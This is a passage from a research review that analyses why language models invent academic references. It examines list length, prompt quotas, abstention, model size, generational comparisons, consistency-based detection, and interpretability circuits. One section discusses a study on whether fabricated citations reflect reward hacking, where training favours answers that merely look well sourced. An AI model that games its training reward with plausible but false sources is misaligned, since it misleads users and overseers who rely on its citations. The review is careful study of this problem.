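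These figures may not come from separate requests. The total of about 12,000 references per model suggests that they do, since requesting 5, 10 and 15 references on each of 50 topics in eight styles would yield exactly 12,000. But a caption in the appendix describes the same averages as covering the first 5, 10 or 15 references for each prompt. If the researchers cut longer lists short, the figures show that later references are worse, but not that asking for more references makes the earlier ones worse.

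Chen and colleagues also examined how the error rate varied with a reference's position in the list. Across all models and list lengths, the first two references had noticeably fewer errors than the third, after which the error rate stayed roughly level. They conclude that models use their most reliable knowledge first.

However, a constant error rate after the second reference does not fit every model. For the pretrained Qwen3-30B, given the averages for lists of five and ten, it would mean that the first two titles were right 102% of the time. Either this model's accuracy kept falling after the second reference, which would support exhaustion, or the larger request also made its first references worse, which would need another explanation.

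### Ten, twenty or thirty references

In the appendix to GhostCite, by contrast, Xu and colleagues report no consistent correlation between the number of references requested at once and the share that were invalid. For each combination of model, research area, batch size and search setting, they collected 120 references, as twelve lists of ten, six of twenty or four of thirty. They infer that the cause is the models' limited bibliographic knowledge, not the quantity of output. But the two explanations are compatible, because requesting more references increases the invalid share only when the model lacks the knowledge to supply them.

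The two studies tested different ranges of list lengths, which may explain part of their disagreement. Suppose the first two references in every list are 30 percentage points more accurate than the rest. Average accuracy then falls by 8 points between lists of five and fifteen, but by only 4 between lists of ten and thirty, which would be hard to detect in a single model. This can't be the whole explanation if the models in the two studies behave alike, because the nine open models lost an average of 5.5 points between lists of ten and fifteen.

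GhostCite also included much larger models, which may have memorized more than thirty papers in many areas. Only 14% of DeepSeek V3.1's references were invalid overall, so it can't often have run out of real papers to cite. Hunyuan's were 95% invalid, so a longer list could hardly raise the rate. A quota should have the clearest effect on models between these extremes, and looking for one pattern across all thirteen models could miss it.

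Differences in how references were matched are a less likely explanation. GhostCite compares only titles, but title accuracy also fell in the test of nine open models. Missing data could matter more, because GhostCite leaves out responses that its software could not read, about half of those from one model and over a third of those from another. If long lists were unreadable more often, and the unreadable lists were less accurate than average, GhostCite would overstate the accuracy of long lists.

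A decisive experiment would request lists of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30 references, using the same models, topics and checking method throughout. Each request would be worded both as "exactly ten" and as "up to ten", with the number changed to match, to separate the effect of a list's length from the effect of requiring a fixed number. The researchers would count the real works in each list as well as the share invented, and compare the first five entries across all lengths. To test whether early errors lead to later ones, they could also supply the first few entries, sometimes real and sometimes invented, and have the model continue the list.

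### One reference, or ten from a supplied list

Models often fabricated references even when Topaz and colleagues asked for only one. Their task was harder in another way, though, because a model had to fill a particular gap in a passage and could not just name the best-known paper on the topic.

Asking for a certain number of references also leads to little fabrication when the model has real records to choose from. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, models could cite at most 10 of the 30 papers they were shown. They treated this limit as a target, citing between 9.6 and 10.0 papers on average. At most 1.2% of their citations matched none of the papers shown, and the figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 0.36%. Without the limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers.

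### Answers without a request for sources

In the control condition, 3,030 answers contained no references. Naser argues from this that hallucination is "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic" and that efforts to reduce it should focus on how people ask for references.

Naser forbade references in the prompt and also used a stricter test to detect them than elsewhere in the audit. The software counted a reference only if it found at least two of three features: an author and year, a journal or conference name, and a DOI or a volume with page numbers. A sentence that credited an idea to "Vaswani et al. (2017)" would not have counted.

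Even a perfect control of this kind could not support the conclusion. Its answers contained no references at all, so it can show when references appear but not why some are false. When the models did cite, the same kind of request produced both real and invented papers, so the request alone can't explain why some were invented.

### One question with four instructions

A more informative experiment changes the instruction without forbidding references. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models. Three were base models, which have only been pretrained, and nine had been further trained to follow instructions. Each version answered every question under four conditions.

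| Instruction added to the question | Answers with a citation (%) | Citations per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 0.87 |
| Give at least two academic citations | 66.6 | 1.48 |
| Give a thorough answer of several paragraphs | 70.2 | 0.97 |
| Uncertainty is better than a wrong citation | 31.9 | 0.46 |

About two thirds of the answers cited something without an added instruction to cite. Some of the questions themselves asked for a citation, so this doesn't show that models cite unprompted.

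In the versions with further training, asking for citations raised the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer raised it only to 45%, so length explains a small part of the increase. These figures include corrections for citations that the software had wrongly accepted as real. Under the checking procedure Naboulsi registered in advance, asking for citations raised the share from 32% to 57%.

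The measure counts answers with any false citation rather than individual false references, which makes the increase look larger. If every citation had a 40% chance of being false, an answer with one citation would count as fabricated 40% of the time and an answer with two independent citations 64% of the time. The wording "at least two" also sets a small quota. In a later analysis of fifteen versions, Naboulsi compared the effect of the request in trained and base models. The odds ratio, where 1 means no difference, was 6.75, but fell to 2.28 after adjustment for the number of citations.

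The three original base models fabricated less when asked for citations, but they rarely cited anything, and one included a citation in only 5% of its answers. A fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for citations, as the trained models did, and its fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72%. These results do not show that untrained models are less prone to fabricating citations.

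Naboulsi tested whether training rewards models for answers that merely look well sourced, and concluded that this is possible but unproven, since ordinary instruction-following could produce the same results. The experiment also suggests that Naser's categories, "prompt-induced" and "intrinsic", are not mutually exclusive. The wording of the prompt strongly affects how many references a model attempts, while what the model has retained limits how many of them can be right.

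### Citation style and forced formats

Chen and colleagues found small differences between eight citation styles, including APA, Chicago and IEEE, but none were statistically significant in any field of the reference. The DOI came closest to significance (p = 0.058), and even there the style explained less than 1% of the variation.

Every response used the same JSON template, so the test could not show whether field order affects accuracy. The template listed the title first, so a model could use it to predict the authors, whereas an ordinary APA reference begins with the authors.

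GhostCite also required JSON throughout, so neither study can show whether the format increases fabrication. However, the GhostCite prompt removed most ways of expressing doubt. It fixed the number of references, banned explanations and apologies, and allowed the DOI to be empty but not the authors, title, venue or year. It also asked for "realistic and credible references", which could be read as a request for plausible ones.

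If a model had declined in plain words, the software would have recorded a formatting error and excluded the response from the hallucination rate. Claude Sonnet 4 returned all 28,800 references that Xu and colleagues requested, and 21.8% of them were invalid. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would need to send the same request with and without the template, and let the model return a shorter list both times.

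### Permission to abstain and its cost

Some prompts include both a quota and a request for caution. Naser's asked for at least eight papers, but only ones the model was confident exist. The totals suggest that most models followed the quota more closely than the request for caution. Assuming each model picked five papers from every supplied list, Llama 4 Scout gave about ten references per request from memory, GPT-4o-mini about eight and Claude Haiku 4.5 about six.

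By the same calculation, GPT-5-mini gave fewer than one. It may have prioritized caution, or many of its answers may have been empty or unreadable to the software. Caution would not have made it accurate, because about three quarters of the few references it gave from memory would have been unmatched. The calculation is rough, and it fails for GPT-5-nano, which had more unmatched references than the calculation allows. Models still invented half of the references on one topic when Seifi and Seyfi banned fabrication.

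Explicit permission to be unsure has a much larger effect on how often models cite. In Naboulsi's experiment, it cut the share of answers with a citation from 67.7% to 31.9%, and the total number of citations from 9,414 to 4,950. Naboulsi also says these models almost never declined to answer, so most of them seem to have answered without references.

Producing fewer references is an improvement only if the model drops a larger share of the invented references than of the real ones. If it dropped equal shares of both, the remaining references would be no more reliable than before. The benefit therefore depends on whether the model can identify which of its references are doubtful.

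The results of Topaz and colleagues suggest how many real references are lost when a model declines more often, although they compare two models instead of two instructions. Claude Opus 4.8, which declined about half of the requests, named a real paper in 37.7% of its responses. Claude Opus 4.6, which rarely declined, did so in at least 77.6%. Per 100 requests, Opus 4.8 produced at least 40 fewer real papers and at most 12 fewer fabricated ones than Opus 4.6. By this measure, Opus 4.8 is the better choice only for a user who considers one invented reference worse than the loss of about three real ones.

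The real papers that Opus 4.8 did not supply may have been less useful than this suggests, because the researchers checked whether each paper existed, not whether it supported the passage. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference had itself been fabricated, so there was no genuine original to restore, and declining was a reasonable answer.

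## Comparisons of model size and model generation

The more papers a model has retained, the less often it must either decline to give a reference or invent one. Larger models can store more references, and newer ones may have learned from more text or learned it better. A comparison between models can test either idea only if it separates retaining more papers from answering less often.

### How much a model can store

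Researchers measure storage in bits. One bit can distinguish two equally likely options, and ten bits can distinguish 1,024. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on made-up biographies so they could count the bits. They drew each person's birth date from 67,200 possibilities, which takes 16 bits, and picked a birth city, university, subject and employer at random. The employer determined the city where the person worked, so that city added no bits. Each person's details came to about 47 bits, not counting the name.

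When the models were trained on each fact 1,000 times, they stored about 2 bits per parameter (weight), whatever their size. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. The wording varied between exposures, so the models had to learn the facts and not just particular sentences.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on larger and larger sets of random token strings, which contain no patterns to generalise from. The stored information stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure and got only about 0.8 bits, so the figure depends heavily on the set-up. The most relevant range here is 1 to 2 bits, because a reference resembles a made-up biography more than a random string.

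### The space a scholarly index would take

The index OpenAlex gives a rough idea of how many references there are to learn. It lists 477 million works, including 192 million recently added from the registry DataCite and from repositories (OpenAlex, 2026). Excluding all the recent additions, some of which are datasets and software (OpenAlex, 2025), leaves about 285 million works. The next table shows the estimated number of bits in one reference for a model that already knows academic English and publishers' numbering conventions.

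| Field | Assumption | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Ten words, each a choice among 256 | 80 |
| Authors | Four names, each a choice among about 32,000 | 60 |
| Venue | A choice among 32 | 5 |
| Year | A choice among 8 | 3 |
| Volume and pages | Volume follows from the year; 1,024 possible first pages and 8 lengths | 13 |
| DOI | Five arbitrary digits | 17 |
| Total | | 178 |

The whole index then comes to about 51 billion bits. The assumptions are guesses, but the total isn't very sensitive to any one of them. If each title word took 12 bits instead of 8, the total would rise by less than a quarter. At 2 bits per parameter, the index would fill a model with 25 billion parameters, and at 1 bit it would fill one with 51 billion.

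| Model | Parameters (billions) | Share of capacity at 2 bits (%) | Share of capacity at 1 bit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 | 181 | 362 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 | 79 | 159 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 23 | 47 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 | 6 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 | 1.6 | 3 |

The last four are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The table counts all of their parameters because Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts lost only about a quarter of its storage capacity, even though it used under 9% of its parameters at a time.

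A 14-billion-parameter model could not hold the index even if it learned nothing else. Kimi K2.5 could hold it in a few percent of its capacity, yet 47.2% of its references in Naser's audit scored below 80, and 23.8% scored below 65. Kimi also had to store everything else in its training text, but a shortage of space seems unlikely to be the main reason for its errors.

### Space or exposures

The other possible limit is how often each paper appears in the training text. The experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li suggests that this matters more as the text gets noisier. When seven eighths of the text was junk, storage of facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20, to about 0.05 bits per parameter. At that rate the index would need a trillion parameters. With the same share of junk, storage of facts that appeared 1,000 times was about 0.8 bits per parameter. The two limits are therefore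 linked, because a fact that appears rarely needs far more parameters per bit.

When the useful passages began with a special marker, similar to a website's name, the loss caused by the junk shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The regular format of reference lists might help a model in the same way.

A second estimate, from *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024), is that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorize the roughly 15 billion facts in Wikidata if training went through them 100 times. At that rate, 285 million references would need about 133 billion parameters if each counts as seven facts. In the paper's experiments, models memorized almost nothing accurately with fewer than about 35 passes.

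Few papers are likely to get that many exposures. Zhong and colleagues found almost no mentions in public training text of papers with four or fewer citations. For most papers, then, a very large model is probably limited more by the number of exposures than by capacity, while a small model lacks enough of both.

The 35-pass figure comes from models with at most about half a billion parameters, and larger ones may learn from fewer exposures. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) links a model's size, by a power law, to how frequently facts must appear in the training data before the model starts to learn them. This complicates the size test proposed in the chapter on theory. If a larger model invents fewer references, the reason may be that it can store more information or that it needs fewer exposures to learn each paper.

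### Factual questions across 93 models

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) measures how model size affects the recall of facts without outside sources. The test has 1,400 questions, ranging from easy to very obscure, and Li excluded 89 ambiguous ones from scoring. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. After controlling for size, Li detected no difference in accuracy between older and newer models. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number active at a time.

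The gains from size were largest on moderately obscure questions, as the capacity explanation predicts. But Li sorted the questions by difficulty based on which of six increasingly large models could answer them, so the pattern is partly a result of the sorting.

About a quarter of the questions are similar to a test of references. They name a computer scientist and ask for the person's research area and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably answer these questions for researchers with 10 to 50 citations. That model has ample capacity to store such facts, so this result also suggests that they appeared too rarely in its training data.

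### Larger and smaller models in the same family

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* provides the cleanest size comparison that uses references, between Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, because the models belong to the same generation and their developer publishes their sizes. The table shows how many correct titles each model produced per list.

| References requested | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
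| 5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 15 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

The models did almost equally well on short lists, but the larger one did better on longer lists. One would expect this if both had retained the best-known papers on a topic and the larger model had also retained some less familiar ones.

Qwen3-30B, a newer model of nearly the same total size as Qwen2.5-32B, got more titles right in lists of five (55.2% against 45.8%), about as many in lists of ten, and fewer in lists of fifteen. The newer generation was not consistently better at a similar size, which agrees with Li's result for facts.

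In two further pairs from Naser's audit, the larger model had the lower hallucination rate. The rate was 49.4% for Llama 4 Scout and 33.5% for the larger Maverick, and 23.3% for GPT-5-nano and 11.4% for the larger GPT-5-mini. A lower rate can result from more correct references or from fewer answers, so the next table gives the number of references in each class. It also includes the models used later to compare generations.

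| Model | References | Confirmed (80 or more) | Probable (65–79) | Below 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 4,531 | 2,811 | 1,610 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 5,393 | 1,754 | 958 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 2,526 | 180 | 587 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 3,149 | 75 | 331 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 4,282 | 2,237 | 1,305 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 3,964 | 2,291 | 1,490 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 2,949 | 2,326 | 1,559 |

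Maverick, the larger model, had 862 more confirmed references than Scout, although it gave fewer references in total. Its main advantage was getting the details right rather than naming more real papers, since its confirmed and probable matches add up to slightly fewer than Scout's. It also had about 650 fewer references with no acceptable match. If about 3,030 of each model's references came from the lists that Naser seems to have supplied, about 75% of Scout's remaining references scored below 80, compared with 53% of Maverick's.

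The GPT-5 pair is much weaker evidence. By the same calculation, GPT-5-mini gave only about 525 references from memory and GPT-5-nano about 260. The difference in their scores could come mostly from how they handled the lists, since a model that copied only the titles would lose points for the missing authors and years. Naser suggests that the Llama models differ more in capacity than the GPT-5 models do, but OpenAI has not published the sizes of its two models.

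### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

The best-known comparison of model generations is now mainly of historical interest. In April 2023, Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write short papers on 42 topics, including the original purpose of Stonehenge, the health effects of e-cigarettes and the impact of Brexit on the British economy. They chose broad topics of the kind first-year students at American universities write about. Each prompt asked for about 2,000 words and at least five scholarly sources. The 84 papers contained 636 references.

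| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| References | 222 | 414 |
| Fabricated (%) | 55 | 18 |
| – journal articles | 73 | 18 |
| – books | 23 | 8 |
| – book chapters | 70 | 70 |
| – websites | 50 | 10 |
| Real works cited with a substantive error (%) | 43 | 24 |
| – wrong author | 14 | 6 |
| – wrong title | 6 | 3 |
| – wrong year | 22 | 16 |
| – wrong journal (articles) | 14 | 4 |
| – wrong volume, issue or pages (articles and chapters) | 34 | 13 |

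GPT-4 had clearly learned more real references than GPT-3.5. It cited 340 real works, compared with 101 for GPT-3.5, and fabricated fewer even though it gave nearly twice as many references. On average, a paper generated by GPT-4 had about eight real references and two fabricated ones, while one generated by GPT-3.5 had between two and three of each. GPT-3.5 also cited fewer than the required five works in 12 of its papers. In one, it added a warning that the entries were only samples, not actual sources.

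Book chapters were the exception, as each model fabricated 70% of the chapters it cited. The samples are small, at 10 chapters for GPT-3.5 and 23 for GPT-4, but the result is plausible because authors often cite a book without naming its chapters. Some of the fabricated chapter citations also named books that did not exist, but only 2% of the fabricated article citations named a nonexistent journal.

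The study can't show why GPT-4 did better. OpenAI did not disclose the models' sizes or training data, so the improvement could come from more parameters, more exposures, better training or a combination. The study also used easy, widely covered topics, and GPT-4's fabrication rate on specialised subjects could have been much higher than 18%.

### GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini

Naser reports an even larger improvement between two later OpenAI models, from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini. The newer model mostly answered less. It had 3,224 confirmed and probable matches, compared with 6,519 for GPT-4o-mini, and most of the 3,224 probably came from the supplied lists. Without the lists, roughly 74% of GPT-4o-mini's references and 77% of GPT-5-mini's would score below 80, so the whole improvement may come from GPT-5-mini giving so few references from memory.

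The two models also aren't direct equivalents. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card lists two small models. One succeeds GPT-4o-mini, and the other, a reasoning model, succeeds o4-mini. OpenAI offers developers the reasoning model as GPT-5-mini, so Naser compared a reasoning model with one that answers directly.

SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used, allows fairer comparisons. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* lists scores for three pairs of OpenAI models tested without web access. Most answers in the table that are neither right nor wrong are abstentions.

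| Older model → successor | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 without reasoning | 44 → 46 | 52 → 47 | 4 → 7 |
| o3 → GPT-5 with reasoning | 54 → 55 | 46 → 40 | 0 → 5 |
| o4-mini → GPT-5-mini with reasoning | 24 → 22 | 75 → 26 | 1 → 52 |

All of the successors made fewer errors, but none got many more answers right. GPT-5-mini had by far the largest drop in errors. It declined to answer more often than o4-mini but seems to have stored no more facts. Li found a similar change on the most obscure questions. When GPT-4.1 and its mini version lacked the answer, they gave a wrong one 98–99% of the time, compared with 3–4% for the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.

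### Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5

The hallucination rate of Anthropic's small model rose from 48.8% for Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Naser suggests that safety training changed how the model handles uncertainty, that the new training data contained fewer academic records, or that Anthropic did not test references during development. The audit does not provide enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

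Li found a decline of similar size, from 54.3% of factual questions answered correctly to 47.1%, and attributes such declines mainly to more frequent refusals. Refusals can explain why Haiku 4.5 named about 1,000 fewer real papers than Haiku 3.5 in Naser's audit, but not why it gave slightly more references with no acceptable match. If the model had only become more cautious, both numbers should have fallen.

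However, formatting may explain part of the increase. If Haiku 4.5 chose five papers from every list, it could have given at most 3,804 references from memory, but 3,885 scored below 80, so some papers copied from the lists must have failed to match. If Haiku 4.5 left out authors and years more often than Haiku 3.5, its hallucination rate would rise even if its memory for papers had not changed. At the lower cut-off of 65, the gap between the two versions shrinks from 8 percentage points to 3.6.

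### Models retrained on reasoning

Further training can also change what a model recalls without changing its size. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* compares two Qwen2.5 models with the versions that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its reasoning model R1, a process called distillation. In lists of fifteen references, the 14-billion-parameter model's share of correct titles fell from 29.1% to 10.9% after retraining, and its share of fully correct references from 2.9% to 0.4%. The researchers conclude that this training favours the structure of reasoning over memorized facts.

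The results for the 32-billion-parameter model are less clear. The paper's text describes the retrained version as worse in every field, but its table shows the two versions tied on authors, at about 13%. In lists of five, the retrained version did better on authors and years and equally well on titles. Its DOI score fell the most, from 53.5% to 18.8%, but the original model's score may be inflated if the checking program accepted DOIs that belonged to other papers. A retrained Qwen3 model with only 8 billion parameters got twice as many titles right as the retrained 14-billion-parameter model, so the larger model's collapse may have had a cause particular to that model.

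Letting models reason before answering raised accuracy in 18 of the 30 models Li tested, and raised average accuracy across all 30 by 2.3 points. The benefit disappeared on the most obscure questions, which suggests that reasoning helps a model recall facts it has stored but can't supply missing ones. Mobini and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 gave more verifiable references at a higher reasoning effort.

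### Why GPT-5 appears worse than GPT-5-mini

Xu and colleagues found that 50.9% of GPT-5's references were invalid, while Naser's rate for the smaller GPT-5-mini was 11.4%. If these numbers were comparable, they would contradict most of the evidence that larger models recall more.

Several differences between the audits make GPT-5 look worse. The 50.9% is an average of 42.5% with search and step-by-step reasoning off and 59.0% with both on, so only the 42.5% describes closed-book answers. GPT-5 also had to meet a fixed quota, while GPT-5-mini probably copied most of its references from lists of real papers.

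Without those lists, about 63% of GPT-5-mini's references would fail even at Naser's lower cut-off of 65. This figure comes from about 525 references and was calculated with a different matching rule, so it doesn't show how much better GPT-5 is. The SimpleQA results are a fairer comparison because both models answered the same questions. With reasoning, GPT-5 got 55% right and GPT-5-mini got 22%.

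### The models of late 2026

No published closed-book test of references seems to cover the GPT-6 series, the Claude 5 series or Gemini 4. Mobini and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, and the newest models in the study by Topaz and colleagues were released in May 2026. Voss's result for Gemini 4 Carbon concerns factual questions, not references.

The two Claude 5 models in Li's test, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 80.5% and 68.2% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 82.6% for GPT-5.5. These scores give no credit for abstaining, which lowers the results of cautious models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, down from 73.5% for Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the drop mainly to refusals. That is consistent with how often Opus 4.8 declined in the tests by Topaz and colleagues.

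On the most obscure questions, the best models were right only 22–28% of the time, and Li thinks some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. If the same limits apply to bibliographic records, even the strongest of these models will have retained few details of little-cited papers. Without search, whether a model invents a reference to such a paper will then depend mostly on whether it declines to give one.

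## Whether a model can tell that it is inventing a reference

A model can decline to give a reference at the right moments only if something inside it differs between recalling a paper and making one up. Researchers look for that difference by questioning a model and comparing its answers, and by measuring its internal activity while it processes a name or a reference.

### Asking repeatedly who wrote the paper

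Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, borrowed a method from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. They picked 200 computer science topics at random and asked six models for five titles on each, or 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as invented if a Bing search for its exact words found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles, and each agreed with the search on at least 99. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and the other models invented 59.6% to 76.7%.

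The researchers then asked each model, in three separate sessions, who had written each work. They showed the model its own answers in pairs and asked how much the names overlapped, from 0 to 100%. They averaged these overlaps to score each title, counting an answer without names as no overlap. For comparison, they asked the model directly whether the work existed. They worded this question in three ways, asked each version ten times and recorded the share of "yes" answers.

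They measured both methods by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4, the question about authors scored 0.878 and the best direct question scored 0.887. The question about authors worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Both methods worked poorly for GPT-3 and the two smaller Llama 2 models.

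Agrawal and colleagues published the scores of 30 randomly chosen real titles and 30 randomly chosen invented titles from each of two models. The table shows how many scored above 0.5.

| Model | Real titles above 0.5 | Invented titles above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| ChatGPT | 16 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

If GPT-4's other titles followed the same pattern, keeping only those above 0.5 would leave about 372 real titles and 31 invented ones. This would reduce the invented share from 47% to about 8%, but it would also discard about 160 real titles.

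The real titles that the test rejects would mostly be the less familiar ones. The textbook "Database System Concepts" scored 1, while "High-Level Synthesis for Real-time Digital Signal Processing", which is also real, scored 0. A model may remember a title but not its authors, and this test can't distinguish such a title from an invented one. Zhong and colleagues found that models can rarely say who wrote little-cited papers, so the test will reject many obscure works.

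Some invented references also pass. GPT-4 made up the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and all three times attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real textbook "Introduction to Operations Research".

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that hallucination is partly a problem of how models generate text, since a model can often detect an invented title using the same weights that produced it. Their results support this insofar as a model that checked its titles this way could leave out many false ones, but they don't show that a different way of generating text would supply the missing real papers.

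### Agreement between runs and between models

Researchers can also measure agreement between answers without asking follow-up questions. Naser grouped the distinct titles in the audit of ten models by how many models gave each one for the same prompt, and separately by how often one model repeated a title.

| Who gave the title | Titles that matched a real work (%) |
|---|---|
| One model | 16.5 |
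| Two models | 87.4 |
| Three models | 91.8 |
| Four models | 92.1 |
| Five or more models | 97 |
| The same model, in one of three runs | 28.6 |
| The same model, in two or three runs | 88.9 |

These differences are probably too large, because the audit's total seems to include papers that the models picked from lists Naser supplied. Several models could easily pick the same paper from one list, and every paper on it presumably existed. This may also explain why GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano agreed more than any other pair. Of the distinct titles they gave, 54% came from both, compared with 15–25% for most pairs. Naser suggests that they agreed because models from the same family share training, but most of GPT-5-mini's references, and nearly all of GPT-5-nano's, probably came from the lists.

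Small errors also widen the gap. If one model changes two words in a real title, the altered title will probably appear only once and may fail to match, even though the model was recalling a real paper.

Xu and colleagues measured repetition in GhostCite with a stability score:

stability = 1 − (distinct titles / all references)

If a model gives 120 references but only 50 distinct titles, its stability score is 1 − 50/120, or 0.58. Valid references had higher scores than invalid ones in all 13 models. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 0.58 for valid references and 0.23 for invalid ones, while GPT-5 scored 0.51 and 0.04.

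The score partly depends on the number of references in each group, because a larger group has more chances to repeat a title. That favours DeepSeek's valid references, which were about 86% of its total. It can't explain the result for Hunyuan, whose references were 95% invalid. Those invalid references had far more chances to repeat but scored only 0.02, against 0.35 for the valid ones. Copying is a bigger concern. The models seem to have taken some real titles from the example papers in the prompts, which would make valid references look more stable than if the models had relied on memory alone.

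### Why inventions seldom coincide

The probability that two independent answers to the same question are identical is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the possible answers:

P(same answer) = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Suppose a user asks for one paper on a topic. The model names a certain real paper with probability 0.6, and the other 0.4 is spread evenly over 1,000 invented titles, so each has probability 0.0004. Two runs both name the real paper with probability 0.6², or 0.36. They name the same invented title with probability 1,000 × 0.0004², or 0.00016. If the two answers match, the title is over 2,000 times as likely to be real as invented.

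A model can reproduce a real paper's title more consistently because the training text repeats that exact title. An invented title does not appear in the training text, so many words can fit almost equally well. The model might write "methods", "approaches" or "techniques", and a few such choices can produce thousands of possible titles.

The calculation changes if one false answer is much more likely than the others. If GPT-4 attributed the operations research title to Hillier and Lieberman with a probability of 0.9, three runs would all name them 73% of the time. Agreement therefore shows that a model's probability is concentrated on one answer, which may be false. Different models can also agree on a false answer, because they learn from much of the same text and can pick up the same mistaken association.

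The method also misses real papers that a model lists only occasionally. If a model lists an obscure paper in 20% of runs, two runs will both include it only 4% of the time. A user who keeps only repeated titles will get a more reliable list, but one that is less complete and weighted toward famous papers.

### Models as judges of references

Xu and colleagues also tested whether models can recognise faulty references when asked directly. They showed each of the 13 models 100 references, one at a time, from their audit of published papers. Half of the references were valid. The models could use web search and step-by-step reasoning, and had to answer true or false with a short reason. Their average accuracy was 38%, and the table gives the results for five of them.

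| Model | Valid references accepted (of 50) | Invalid references rejected (of 50) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 6 | 50 | 56 |
| Seed (UI-TARS 1.5) | 31 | 16 | 47 |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 28 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 15 | 27 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that models can't reliably verify references, but the scores are too low for ignorance alone to explain. With equal numbers of valid and invalid references, a judge that ignores the reference and always gives an answer scores 50% on average, no matter how often it answers "true". If Claude Sonnet 4 answered every time, it accepted 35 of the 50 invalid references and only 12 of the 50 valid ones, for a score of 27%. A random guesser would score that low only about once in 500,000 attempts, so the model must have been responding to some real difference between the two groups.

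The choice of references could have created such a difference. In describing the test, the researchers don't explain how they selected the 100 entries. If the valid ones came from the 1,301 real works that their software had failed to match, many would have had garbled or incomplete details. The researchers' prompt was whether the combination of title, authors, year and venue was accurate, so a careful judge might reject those entries. Some of the invalid references may have been real works with wrong details, which made up 136 of the 739 invalid references in the audit. A search could also find an invalid reference in other papers' bibliographies, as with the wrong AugMix title that sixteen papers used.

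Missing answers are another possible cause. The description includes no rule for scoring empty or unreadable responses. If the researchers counted these as wrong, a model that failed to answer 46 of 100 questions and guessed on the other 54 would score 27% on average, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.

An earlier result also suggests that the references or the scoring caused the low scores. When Kim and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro without lookups, it wrongly flagged only 5% of valid references, but in this test it failed to accept 60%. The 38% figure is therefore poor evidence of how well models judge ordinary references. It also doesn't measure whether a model can detect its own inventions, because the references came from published papers.

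### Circuits for familiar and unfamiliar names

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the calculations that lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer a question or decline it. They broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept, and worked out which features strengthened or weakened others. A chain of these influences is called a circuit.

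One group of features makes the model more likely to reply that it can't answer, and this group is active by default in a chat. Features associated with known people and known answers suppress it when the question contains a familiar name. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologised and declined to answer when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name.

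The researchers tested the circuit by changing the strength of its features. When they strengthened the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. When they weakened those features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave vague answers. But the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism, because strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and the changes that worked were much larger than the features' normal activity.

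The researchers also asked the model to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name weakly activated the "known answer" features, and suppressing those features strongly enough made the model decline for Karpathy too. The model had apparently recognised his name without having a correct paper to offer.

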